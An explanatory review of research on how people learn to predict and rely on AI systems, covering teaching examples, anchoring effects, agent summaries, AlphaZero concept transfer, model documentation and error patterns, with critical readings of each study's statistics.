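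This score and the workers' deferral rate imply that they let the AI answer about 60% of the questions it would get right and 51% of those it would get wrong. These figures don't purely measure how well workers predicted the AI's failures, because a worker with an accurate mental model might still defer on a question they couldn't answer themselves. But the figures show that workers had little ability to tell the AI's strong topics from its weak ones.

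The untaught workers had a significantly higher deferral score (57.8%), but probably not because they understood the AI better. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that some of them worked out an answer, saw that the AI agreed, and deferred to it to save typing.

The taught workers' advantage came from the questions they answered themselves. They may have known when the AI would fail, as the researchers believe. But they had also just practised on nine questions with feedback, which may have made them better readers, and they may have used the button to avoid the hardest questions. The experiment had no group that practised the reading task without learning about the AI.

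Workers with accurate rules scored 62.8% overall, compared with 53.5% for the other taught workers (*p* = 0.01). Again, almost all the difference came from the questions they answered themselves (73.9% against 60.6%), while their deferral scores were similar (53.4% and 50.0%). Careful readers are likely both to write accurate rules and to answer correctly, so the difference doesn't show that the rules helped. Mozannar told MIT News that people with accurate rules didn't always follow them, and that the researchers didn't know why.

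Two of the 11 topics never appeared in the nine examples. On those topics, the taught workers' deferral score was 43.0%, compared with 51.4% on the topics they had studied. The untaught group scored about the same on both sets (56.7% and 57.8%). The model of the learner predicts the taught workers' drop, since people who can't recall a relevant example return to their starting habit. However, few test questions came from the two topics, and the margin of error for the 43.0% was about 17 points. Both groups had higher overall scores on the two topics than on the other nine (70.9% against 56.8% for taught workers, and 72.9% against 56.0% for untaught workers), so those questions were probably easier.

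The program also chose the nine examples without any information about the workers' starting habits or abilities. In the simulations, lacking this information, combined with errors in how learners judged the regions, removed most of the benefit of teaching. The experiment is therefore a weak test of the full method. A fairer test would first measure which questions each person gets wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues warn that someone could misuse this kind of teaching. An employer could train workers to defer to the AI on anything by faking its answers in the teaching set. Even genuine answers could mislead workers if the employer picked only the correct ones.

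### Strengths first or weaknesses first

A lesson about one topic may change people's opinion of the AI in general, but the model of the learner assumes that it changes only their opinion of the AI on that topic. In the worked example, both chosen examples show the AI doing better than the person. If the person concluded that the AI was better at everything and always deferred to it, they would make 37 errors, two more than before the teaching.

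In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested whether people's first impressions of a system have too much influence on their later judgments of it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The study used a real system that searched cooking videos for actions and objects, such as someone washing a carrot. Participants had to find out whether the staff in 30 videos were following kitchen rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards.

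Four of the rules involved things the system recognised well, and four involved things it recognised badly. About half of the 110 participants began with the first kind and the rest with the second. Half of each group also saw explanations of the system's results, including the video segments it had relied on and its confidence.

Participants who started with the system's strengths misjudged significantly more of the rules. Participants who started with its weaknesses underestimated its accuracy on the things it recognised well, and were less confident in these estimates. Both effects were modest, with order accounting for about 6% of the variation between people in each case. Order made no significant difference to their estimates for the things the system recognised badly.

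Nourani and colleagues conclude that people who see strengths first form a more accurate mental model but rely on the system too much. However, when participants predicted whether the system would match each of 12 video frames to a search, the order made no significant difference. They were right about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Seeing strengths first therefore helped people estimate the system's average accuracy on its strong points, but didn't help them predict its output in particular cases.

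The evidence of over-reliance is also indirect. People who saw the system's strengths first said they used the explanations more, but they ran about as many searches as the others. They may also have been tired by the time they reached the rules that the system handled badly, which came at the end of the task, and this could account for some of their extra mistakes.

Explanations didn't remove the effect of order. They made people more confident in their predictions without making the predictions more accurate, which matches what Hong and Roth later found with GPT-4.

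Earlier research reviewed by Nourani and colleagues suggests that early errors have a lasting effect. One study found that errors at the start reduce people's reliance on a system, while later errors do so only temporarily. Another found that first impressions affected the trust of people who knew the subject, while novices adjusted their trust as they saw more of the system. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), a study of whether finding a system's flaws helps people rely on it appropriately, warns that showing people its weaknesses may anchor them and make them rely on it too little.

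The effect was much smaller in two later experiments with 713 people. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, showed participants blurred photographs, each with a box that an invented classifier had drawn to mark a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it to the right place. In the first experiment, three groups saw the same 40 photographs, and 60% of the boxes were correct overall. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third.

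Order had a small but significant effect on how closely people's final boxes agreed with the classifier's. It had a small, inconsistent effect on the accuracy of their corrections, and didn't change how accurate or trustworthy they thought the classifier was. In the second experiment, people did two sessions and believed that the developers had updated the classifier in between. The classifier's performance in the first session had no significant effect on people's agreement with it.

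Pesenti and colleagues point out that Nourani and colleagues' participants chose what to inspect and couldn't correct the system. The effort of checking may also explain the different results. Anyone can see roughly whether a box surrounds a face, so they hardly need an opinion of the classifier. Checking a kitchen rule properly could mean watching 30 videos, so people had more reason to rely on their impression of the system. If so, order matters most for people who can't easily check the output, such as the blind user with the medicine bottle.

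A designer can reduce the risk by mixing examples of the system's strengths and weaknesses from the start, which is why Pesenti and colleagues recommend a random order within a session. Nourani and colleagues suggest choosing the order by what matters most in the application, because people who saw weaknesses first made fewer mistakes, while those who saw strengths first better estimated what the system could do. Their study didn't test a mixed order, so it doesn't show whether one order can give both benefits.

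### Telling moments from an agent's behaviour

Choosing examples is harder for an agent, because it may take thousands of actions in a single game or journey and most of them reveal very little. A self-driving car that stays in its lane on an empty road behaves like almost any other car, so an hour of random footage may teach a viewer almost nothing about how it handles difficult situations.

Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, published in 2018, picks out the moments when the agent's choice matters most. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives their definition of a summary as a set of *k* clips, each containing *l* consecutive situations and the agent's action in each. The algorithm uses the agent's own expected reward for each action, *Q*(*s*, *a*). *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the formula for the importance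 of a situation:

*I*(*s*) = maxₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Suppose a car is approaching its motorway exit. Its expected reward is 10 if it takes the exit and 4 if it drives past and has to make a detour, so the importance is the difference, 6. On an empty stretch of road, changing lanes might reduce the expected reward from 10 to 9.8, an importance of only 0.2. As the agent runs, the algorithm keeps the *k* most important situations it has found so far. It adds the moments around each situation so that viewers can follow what happens.

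A summary chosen this way could consist of *k* nearly identical exits. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces the old one if the new one is more important. This leaves room for less important situations that show something different.

Huang and colleagues, also in 2018, used a related rule that selects situations where the agent's chosen action has a much higher *Q* than another action. Sequeira and Gervasio considered other criteria in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), such as how often a situation occurs, and chose clips to be as different from one another as possible. They noticed that viewers sometimes couldn't tell which part of a clip to watch, which could make even a well-chosen example useless in a fast game.

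*I Don't Think So* (2021) reports that user studies have found HIGHLIGHTS summaries help people understand what agents can do, but it explains that these summaries can hide differences between agents. For example, two driving agents may both take their exits perfectly while one drives badly everywhere else. Their summaries would look almost the same because HIGHLIGHTS selects the exits for both. The paper proposes showing people situations where the two agents would act differently.

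*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that these measures of importance tend to select extreme situations, where a wrong action would have severe consequences. Such examples help viewers learn how the agent copes with danger, but they are less useful for predicting its ordinary behaviour. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes a summary of critical situations as a restricted view of what the agent can do. Someone who watched only such a summary might also think that the agent faces critical situations far more often than it does.

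The formula also relies on the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. If a car hasn't learned that ice is dangerous, it will estimate about the same reward for every action on an icy road. The situation will get a low score and probably won't appear in the summary, even though passengers need to know about it. To help people predict failures, it would be safer to choose at least some examples by what actually happened.

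The best summary may also depend on the viewer. The 2022 survey describes a 2019 study by Lage and colleagues, who compared ways of choosing examples by how well someone could reconstruct the agent's behaviour from them. They argue that the summary should fit how the particular viewer generalises. Mozannar and colleagues' simulations also suggest that tailoring helps, since the teaching worked much better when the program had information about where the person would go wrong.

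### Chess positions chosen from AlphaZero's concepts

HIGHLIGHTS uses a model's internal states, its *Q* values, only to choose which behaviour the viewer watches. The viewer never sees the values themselves, unlike in the displays tested by Chandrasekaran and colleagues. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, took this further by using the activations of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, to choose positions for teaching four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

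AlphaZero plays better than any person, so the aim was to find ideas that it uses and people don't. Schut and colleagues represented an idea as a direction *v* in the space of AlphaZero's activations. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations *zₜ*⁺ at each step *t* of the continuation it preferred with the activations *zₜ*⁻ in a worse one. They then looked for the simplest direction that was consistently stronger in the preferred continuation:

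minimise ‖*v*‖₁ so that *v* · *zₜ*⁺ ≥ *v* · *zₜ*⁻ for every step *t*

Here ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, and keeping it small makes most entries zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

Many of these directions applied to a single position or represented ideas that people already knew, so the researchers filtered them in two steps. First, they tried to teach each direction to an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full version less than 20% of the time in the relevant positions. This removed 97.6% of them. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games didn't represent them better than human games did. For each remaining direction, they searched for other positions where the same inequalities held and used these as puzzles.

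In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to chase it away, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour mattered because the pawn move weakened the defence of Black's king, which allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost.

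The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles without help. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations and solved new ones based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This made the test close to output prediction, although the grandmasters were looking for the best move rather than trying to imitate the program.

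| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small given how much the results varied between concepts. The puzzle counts imply at least 0.3, which would leave the gain statistically significant but much less certain.

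Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. They assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but note that the new puzzles may still have differed in difficulty from the first ones. The grandmasters may also have learned simply to look for strange moves, which would help with any puzzle where AlphaZero's choice is surprising. The researchers think this is less likely with players who already routinely search for unusual ideas.

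No grandmasters studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, so we can't tell whether the selection mattered. The researchers made this comparison only with the early version of AlphaZero, which improved much more when it trained on positions chosen for a concept than on random ones. But that version trained by adjusting its network over 50 passes through the examples, while each grandmaster saw four puzzles per concept before the test.

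## Is it better to read about a system or to practise with it?

After nine teaching examples, half of the workers in Mozannar and colleagues' study still couldn't write an accurate rule about when to rely on the AI. The researchers could have told them that the AI was bad at questions about plants. People can read a description in seconds, and it can cover cases that a short session would never show. But readers have to remember the description and recognise when it applies, and whoever writes it has to know where the system fails.

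*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared reading with practice directly. Each of the 60 participants, most of whom regularly played video games, flew a simulated aircraft over a map alongside an agent, a second aircraft that followed programmed rules. In four-minute rounds, the pair identified targets as neutral or hostile, then flew closer to the hostile ones to identify their weapons, which could damage the pair's aircraft. Participants could let the agent make its own decisions, tell it where and what to search, or steer it point by point.

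The researchers prepared each group of 20 differently:

- One group read a six-page document on how the agent chose its path and targets, and on its strengths and weaknesses.
- Another played a training round with the agent, in which mistakes cost nothing.
- The control group learned only that the agent would help and how to give it commands.

The readers and the control group also had a training round, but without the agent. Everyone then played four rounds with the agent and took a three-question quiz on what it would do.

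| | Read the document | Practised | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz score (out of 3) | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |
| Does it choose a single nearby target or a distant cluster? | 60.0% | 47.4% | 45.0% |
| Does it make detours on the way to an area it was sent to? | 80.0% | 89.5% | 75.0% |
| Does it prefer an area with six more targets than the others? | 45.0% | 47.4% | 30.0% |
| Average mission score | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |

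The quiz scores didn't differ significantly (*p* = 0.37), and the mission scores were nearly equal. But the quiz was a weak test. With three questions and groups of 20, a prepared group would have needed to outscore the control group by about 0.7 points for an 80% chance of a significant result. The quiz also came after 16 minutes of play with the agent, which gave the control group plenty of time to learn. Even so, the control group scored 1.50, the same as guessing would have if each question offered two answers, as the first did.

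### What people can infer from watching

The quiz question about detours was the easiest to learn the answer to by watching. All groups spent over 70% of their time directing the agent's search, so they could often see what it did on the way to a new area. The people who had practised did best on this question.

The agent's choice of targets is harder to infer. It flies to the nearest target of the kind it is looking for, even if there is a cluster further away. But if the nearest target is part of a cluster, an agent that preferred clusters would make the same choice. A person needs to see a case where the two rules conflict to tell them apart, and unguided practice may not provide one. A document can state the rule in a sentence, but only 12 of the 20 readers answered correctly.

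The last question depends on a cut-off. When the agent makes its own decisions, it gives priority to the quarter of the map with the most targets only if it has at least seven more than any other quarter. Someone watching would need to see several cases just above and below the cut-off to find it. Reading about the agent's rules didn't help much either, and only 9 of the 20 readers answered correctly. Most participants found the formulas behind the agent's priorities too complex to use during play.

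In the two prepared groups, people with AI experience scored lower on the quiz than people without it (1.45 against 2.11). Bowers and colleagues call this trend weak and suggest that the experienced people made assumptions that didn't fit this agent.

### Cautious readers and curious players

Preparation had a clearer effect on how people divided the work. The agent's aircraft could survive more damage, so it made sense to send that aircraft to identify the weapons. Both prepared groups did this more than the control group, mainly in the first two rounds, after which the control group began to catch up. Preparation therefore mostly saved people some early trial and error.

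The readers adopted this division of labour fastest, although eight of them said they needed one or two rounds before they could use what they had read. Many then took it too far and left all the dangerous work to the agent. This usually earned them about 1,300 points: 600 for finding all the targets and 700 for an undamaged aircraft. The bonus for finishing early, which reached 1,260 points in one case, would have required them to identify some weapons themselves, because the agent couldn't identify them all in time. Many people who took that risk lost more points than they gained, so the readers' caution didn't lower their average score.

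People who had practised were more willing to let the agent make its own decisions. Eight of them said this worked well, compared with two of the 40 people in the other groups. Six people in the other groups avoided this mode because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment when points were at stake. But the people who had practised also reported more effort and frustration.

Practice also led people to describe mostly what the agent did, while reading led them to refer more often to its internal processes. In the terms of mental-model research, practice gave people a more functional model of the agent and reading gave them a more structural one.

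This experiment compared one document with one unguided practice round. The practice round didn't include predictions with instant feedback, which might have taught people more.

### Telling people where a model fails

Six pages may be more than people can use. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested "behaviour descriptions", which are single sentences about how a model performs on a particular kind of case. For example, people using a system that captions photographs might be told that it "often describes mountain climbing as skiing". Developers can't always fix such a weakness, because correcting one failure may cause others.

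The 225 participants spotted fake hotel reviews, labelled satellite photographs or identified birds. Some worked alone, and others saw AI answers that the researchers had simulated. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases but on only 3 of 10 cases from two weak areas, such as very short reviews or reviews with many exclamation marks. A third group also saw a behaviour description with each case from a weak area, for example that the AI was right only 20% of the time on cases of this type, so they didn't have to remember the descriptions.

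On reviews and birds, people with the AI and the descriptions did significantly better than people working alone (95% confidence intervals of 6 to 22 and 0 to 16 percentage points, respectively). They did no better on satellite photographs, which people could already label with about 90% accuracy. This comparison combines the benefits of the AI and the descriptions. On all three tasks, the overall accuracy of people with descriptions was not significantly higher than that of people who saw only the AI's answers.

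The best evidence that the descriptions themselves helped comes from two woodpecker species that the AI often confused. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, and the descriptions prevented this. Cabrera and colleagues also think the descriptions made people rely more on the AI in ordinary cases, because a case without a warning seemed safer. But in those cases, too, they report no significant difference between people who had the descriptions and people who saw only the AI's answers.

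People didn't use all the information in the descriptions of the fake review detector. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, choosing the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who did this in both of the AI's weak areas and followed it elsewhere would have got 26 of 30 reviews right (87%). Following the AI every time would have given 22 (73%), and the average participant scored less than that. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Telling people to choose the opposite answer might have worked better than giving them a percentage.

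People also needed practice using the descriptions. On reviews, people who saw the descriptions started at about the same accuracy as those who saw only the AI's answers, then improved by roughly 18 points over the 30 cases. Some people noticed patterns without a description. One participant who saw only the AI's answers concluded that the AI usually recognised the main kind of bird but might get the species wrong, a more general rule than the descriptions gave.

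### Confidence and warnings

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, August 2025) tested how information about an AI's reliability affected 272 people. Participants judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. They did 10 practice cases and 40 paid ones, and were told after each one whether they were right. The AI was right 80% of the time.

| What people saw | Correct decisions |
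|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's suggestion | 79.0% |
| The suggestion, after learning that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The suggestion and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The suggestion and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The last row is how the researchers showed the AI's strengths and weaknesses. They trained a second model to group people by how often the AI was wrong about them, then displayed the AI's accuracy for the relevant group.

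Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI, and only they beat the 80% that anyone could have scored by always accepting the suggestion. Adding the accuracy figure to the suggestion raised scores by 2.5 points, about one and a half standard errors, so this part of the gain could be luck.

Behzad and colleagues' participants saw the number alongside the answer it referred to, which may have made the number more useful than the confidence bars in the visual question answering experiments, which workers saw without the answer.

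These numbers can also mislead people. The researchers chose the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a low figure and half with a high one. Compared with seeing the suggestion alone, seeing a low figure reduced the odds that people followed a wrong suggestion by 39% for confidence and 45% for accuracy on similar people. Seeing a high figure multiplied those odds by 2.8 and 1.9, respectively. So people did pay attention to the numbers, and how much they benefit in practice will depend on how often a real system is wrong when the figure is high.

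The numbers may not have improved people's mental models. Participants who saw them didn't report understanding the AI any better. The display didn't show what the "similar" people had in common, so users couldn't have applied the information to a new case once the display was gone. A sentence such as "the AI is often wrong about very short reviews" would still be useful without the display.

### Tutorials that combine rules and examples

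A tutorial can combine rules with practice. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried to teach 480 people the patterns that an AI used to detect fake hotel reviews. The title refers to one of these patterns, which is that people who invent a stay in a Chicago hotel tend to mention the city rather than specific places.

Some participants read guidelines, for example that fake reviews contain more superlatives. Others judged ten example reviews. After each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. Another group read the guidelines, worked through ten examples and read the guidelines again. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help.

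People who had done a tutorial scored about 60%, and the types of tutorial did not differ significantly. Guidelines alone and randomly chosen examples alone were each significantly better than no tutorial, but the combination was not (*p* = 0.10). Yet 90% of people who got the combination said it was useful, the highest share for any tutorial.

The test measured how well people detected fake reviews, so it is only indirect evidence about their mental models of the AI. But the AI was right about 86% of the time, so anyone who could predict its answers perfectly could have scored about 86% by copying them. A score of 60% suggests that most people had learned only a little of what the AI did, though some may have preferred their own judgment.

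Lai and colleagues had also watched 16 engineering students use the tutorials. Students who got guidelines said there were too many to remember and wanted to see them during the task. Students who got examples were confused about why particular words mattered. Combining the two seemed promising, because guidelines can supply reasons and examples can show how to apply the guidelines.

Having the guidelines available while judging reviews didn't clearly help either. In a second experiment, everyone did the combined tutorial, and most groups also got help during the task. Coloured highlights showing which words pointed to a fake or a genuine review raised accuracy to about 70%. Adding the AI's prediction and guidelines that people could open at any time brought no significant further gain.

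### What pathologists wanted to know

Professionals may want a description before they start. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the AI's general strengths and limitations, its medical point of view and what its designers had optimised it for. They compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for a second opinion, such as whether a colleague's standards match their own.

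In a follow-up, *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) describe how they turned these requests into a set of slides. Standard performance figures weren't enough, because pathologists didn't know how their own accuracy compared with the AI's on each type of case. So the slides gave specific advice. If a pathologist was unsure whether a cancer belonged in grade group 1 or the more severe group 2, and the AI chose group 1, they should consider its answer carefully, because pathologists tend to grade such cases too severely.

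Twenty pathologists studied the slides and then graded biopsies with and without the AI. The 17 who gave feedback afterwards valued this advice most, but only nine mentioned it. Those nine graded 78% of cases correctly with the AI, compared with 72% for the other eight (*p* = 0.003). Without the AI, the two groups scored similarly, at 71% and 69%. This fits the idea that remembering the advice helped, but the researchers made the comparison after the fact and warn that it can't establish causation. Every pathologist saw the slides, so the study can't show how much the slides helped overall.

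Reading without practice had drawbacks here too. One pathologist said it was hard to absorb the material without seeing how the tools worked. Participants also received a short weekly summary, but some may not have read it.

Writing the slides also exposed gaps in what the developers knew. They couldn't say how well the AI handled crushed tissue, for example, because nobody had labelled those cases. Different engineers knew about different odd errors, such as marking half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy, but nobody had collected them. A document can describe only failures that someone has already found, while a user who practises with the system may find new ones.

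### Users who run their own tests

Some people test a system without anyone telling them to. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 chess players choose each move jointly with an AI. One partner chose the type of piece, the other chose the move, and the human decided each turn who did which. The AI played at the level of an average club player and made humanlike mistakes, but the researchers didn't tell the participants how strong it was.

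Some players used turns with an obvious move to test the AI's competence. One let it choose the piece to see whether it would detect a threatened piece.

People learn much more from an easy test when the system fails it than when it passes. Suppose a strong system passes the test 99% of the time and a weak one 90%, and a person initially thinks either is equally likely. After a pass, the probability that the system is weak falls only from 50% to 48%. After a failure, it rises to 91%. Easy tests can therefore reveal a bad system quickly, but passing them is little reason to trust a system with harder cases.

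Free exploration can also lead people to wrong conclusions. One player lost a knight to an early move by the AI and limited the AI's choices from then on. Another became convinced that the AI was making bad moves on purpose. Nargund and colleagues didn't test whether players who probed the AI could predict it better.

### The case for combining them

Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation, structured practice and free exploration. Documentation can give people rules that would take too long to discover, such as the cut-off of seven targets. Guided practice can teach people to recognise when a rule applies, which took the readers in their study a round or two. Exploration lets people try features they would otherwise avoid, and may reveal failures that nobody has written down.

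But no group in their study got a combination, and no group in the other studies got all three parts. The closest test is Lai and colleagues' tutorial, which did no better than its parts. It had no free exploration, and the AI happened to be right on all ten of its examples, so they didn't show people when the AI fails. Behzad and colleagues gave everyone practice with feedback, so their results measure what extra information adds to practice, which was at most about 3.5 points over the AI's suggestions alone.

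The combination is therefore reasonable but has no direct support. Researchers could test it by giving some people a short description, some a guided practice session, some free use of the system and some all three, with the same total time for each group. They would need to test everyone's predictions on new cases before the real task begins, so that the control group doesn't have time to catch up.

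## Do people who predict an AI better also work better with it?

People can learn to predict an AI and still make no better decisions with it. For their predictions to help, they must also be able to answer correctly in some of the cases where the AI fails, know roughly how reliable their own answers are, and be willing to act on their predictions. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone.

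The possible gain from choosing well between one's own answer and an AI's can be large, but it shrinks as their errors overlap more. Suppose a person and an AI are each right 79% of the time and their errors are independent. Both will be wrong on only 0.21 × 0.21 = 4.4% of questions, so a person who always chose the right answer when either had it would score about 96%. If the person fails on half of the questions the AI gets wrong, the maximum falls to 89.5%. If the two fail on exactly the same questions, choosing between their answers can't give more than 79%, however well the person predicts the AI.

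A partly accurate mental model captures only part of this gain. Suppose a person accepts the AI's answer unless they predict a failure, in which case they use their own. Let *p* be the person's accuracy and *q* the AI's. Let *f* be the share of the AI's failures that the person recognises, and *a* the share of its correct answers that they mistake for failures. If the person's own accuracy is the same in all these cases, their joint accuracy is:

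*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)*f* − *q*(1 − *p*)*a*

The second term is what the person gains by correcting the AI, and the third is what they lose by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. When both are right 79% of the time, the formula becomes 79% plus 16.6 points times (*f* − *a*). Class-balanced accuracy in failure prediction is (*f* + 1 − *a*)/2, so each score on that measure corresponds to a joint accuracy:

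| Class-balanced accuracy in predicting failures | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 79.0% |
| 54.24% (the untrained workers in the 2017 experiment) | 80.4% |
| 60% | 82.3% |
| 75% | 87.3% |
| 100% | 95.6% |

A small improvement in prediction is therefore worth only a few points, which a study with 50 people in each group could easily miss.

To decide well whether to use an AI's answer, people need to know their own accuracy as well as the AI's. For example, an AI might be right 70% of the time on a certain kind of question, while a person is right 60% of the time but believes they are right 80% of the time. That person will ignore the AI's answer when they should use it, even if they understand the AI perfectly.

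To work better with an AI, people also have to act on what they know about it. In Cabrera and colleagues' study, people who had read that an AI was right on only 20% of certain hotel reviews still didn't consistently choose the opposite of its answer.

### Error patterns that people can learn

Some AI systems are easier to predict than others with the same accuracy. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) with a game on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers watched objects of different shapes, colours and sizes pass along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Workers could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing, so they never had to judge their own ability. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong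 one, which made accepting worthwhile only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time.

The researchers decided at random which objects were defective, so nobody could tell by looking. People could do well only by learning when Marvin failed. Bansal and colleagues call the division between a system's successes and failures its error boundary, and they varied it in several ways.

One was its simplicity. Workers earned less when they had to learn two combinations that Marvin failed on, such as red squares and small circles, than when they had to learn only one. They also earned less when the objects had more visible features, since each extra feature adds possible explanations for a failure. Different workers got equivalent patterns with different features, so the results don't depend on red being easier to notice than small.

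Marvin failed on every small circle. One worker lost money on a small red one and began overriding Marvin on small red circles, but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones and lost money on those too. The worker eventually realised that colour didn't matter. Most of the worker's mistakes came before round 45, so even a two-feature rule took dozens of examples with feedback to learn.

The other main variable was how consistently Marvin's errors followed the pattern. In some versions, Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the pattern but was always right on the rest. The share of workers who made the best choice still rose over time and reached 100%. In another version, the share stayed close to 50% when Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and on 15% of the others.

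The payoffs may explain some of this. Accepting Marvin's advice outside the pattern earned 4 cents if Marvin was always right there, but if it failed there 15% of the time, accepting earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent and risked losing 16. A worker who had learned the pattern might reasonably have pressed "compute" anyway.

Each version had 25 workers, and the researchers excluded the bottom quarter of performers to remove people who weren't trying. This probably also removed some who tried and failed to learn, so the patterns may be harder to learn than the results suggest.

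Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers choosing between two equally accurate models should pick the one with simpler and more consistent errors, and that these qualities may be worth a small loss of accuracy. Few researchers have followed up the idea. *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper published in July 2026, still notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

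### Finding and teaching the regions where an AI fails

Real models rarely fail on something as simple as small circles, so someone has to find the pattern in a model's failures before teaching it. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated both steps in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. A language model wrote the rules, because half of the people in the nine-example teaching study had failed to write an accurate rule themselves.

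The method starts with data on people. In one task, 25 people judged whether blurred photographs of roads contained a traffic light, first alone and then with an AI. The researchers recorded their answers and when they chose to use the AI's answer. They then trained simple models on the results for 400 photographs to estimate what people would do with the thousands of others.

The program then looks for groups of similar photographs where people rely on the AI too much or too little. It converts each photograph into a list of numbers *e*, arranged so that photographs with similar descriptions have similar numbers, and adds the AI's output *a*. A region is everything close enough to a centre *c*:

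‖*w* ∘ ((*e*, *a*) − *c*)‖ < *γ*

Here *γ* is the region's radius, *w* scales each dimension so that some features can matter more than others, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The program adjusts *c*, *w* and *γ* to find the region where one piece of advice, "use the AI" or "ignore it", would prevent the most errors. It penalises regions that are too large, too small or too mixed for one piece of advice. It then adds more regions one at a time, choosing each to correct remaining errors.

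To describe a region, a language model reads captions of 15 photographs inside it and 5 outside, then writes a short summary that separates them. The program checks the summary by searching for the photograph outside the region that fits it best and the one inside that fits it worst. It gives these to the language model, which writes a new summary. For a group of night-time photographs of empty highways, the first summary included the night and the weather but left out the lack of traffic. A photograph of a busy city street at night revealed this omission, and a later version described a "clear and uncongested highway".

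Participants first read a card with general facts about the AI, such as its accuracy overall and on several kinds of scene. They then had one lesson for each of ten regions. In each lesson, they judged a photograph from the region and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They also saw the region's description, the advice, more photographs, and how often people and the AI were right in that region. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

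### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on the traffic lights and on multiple-choice questions from subjects such as marketing, anatomy and statistics, with GPT-3.5 as the AI. Each group had about 50 people. During the test, some people also saw live recommendations on whether to use the AI's answer whenever a case fell inside one of the regions.

| | Traffic lights | Multiple choice |
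|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With lessons and live recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With live recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points (*p* = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons), or about one more correct answer in a test of 20 photographs. They had no measurable effect on the multiple-choice questions. The plausible effects there range from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 4, so a benefit as large as the one for traffic lights is unlikely.

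Live recommendations didn't help significantly in either task. On the multiple-choice questions, people who got only the recommendations scored 5 points lower than people with the AI alone, though this difference was not significant after correction (*p* = 0.10). They also took 6 seconds longer per question.

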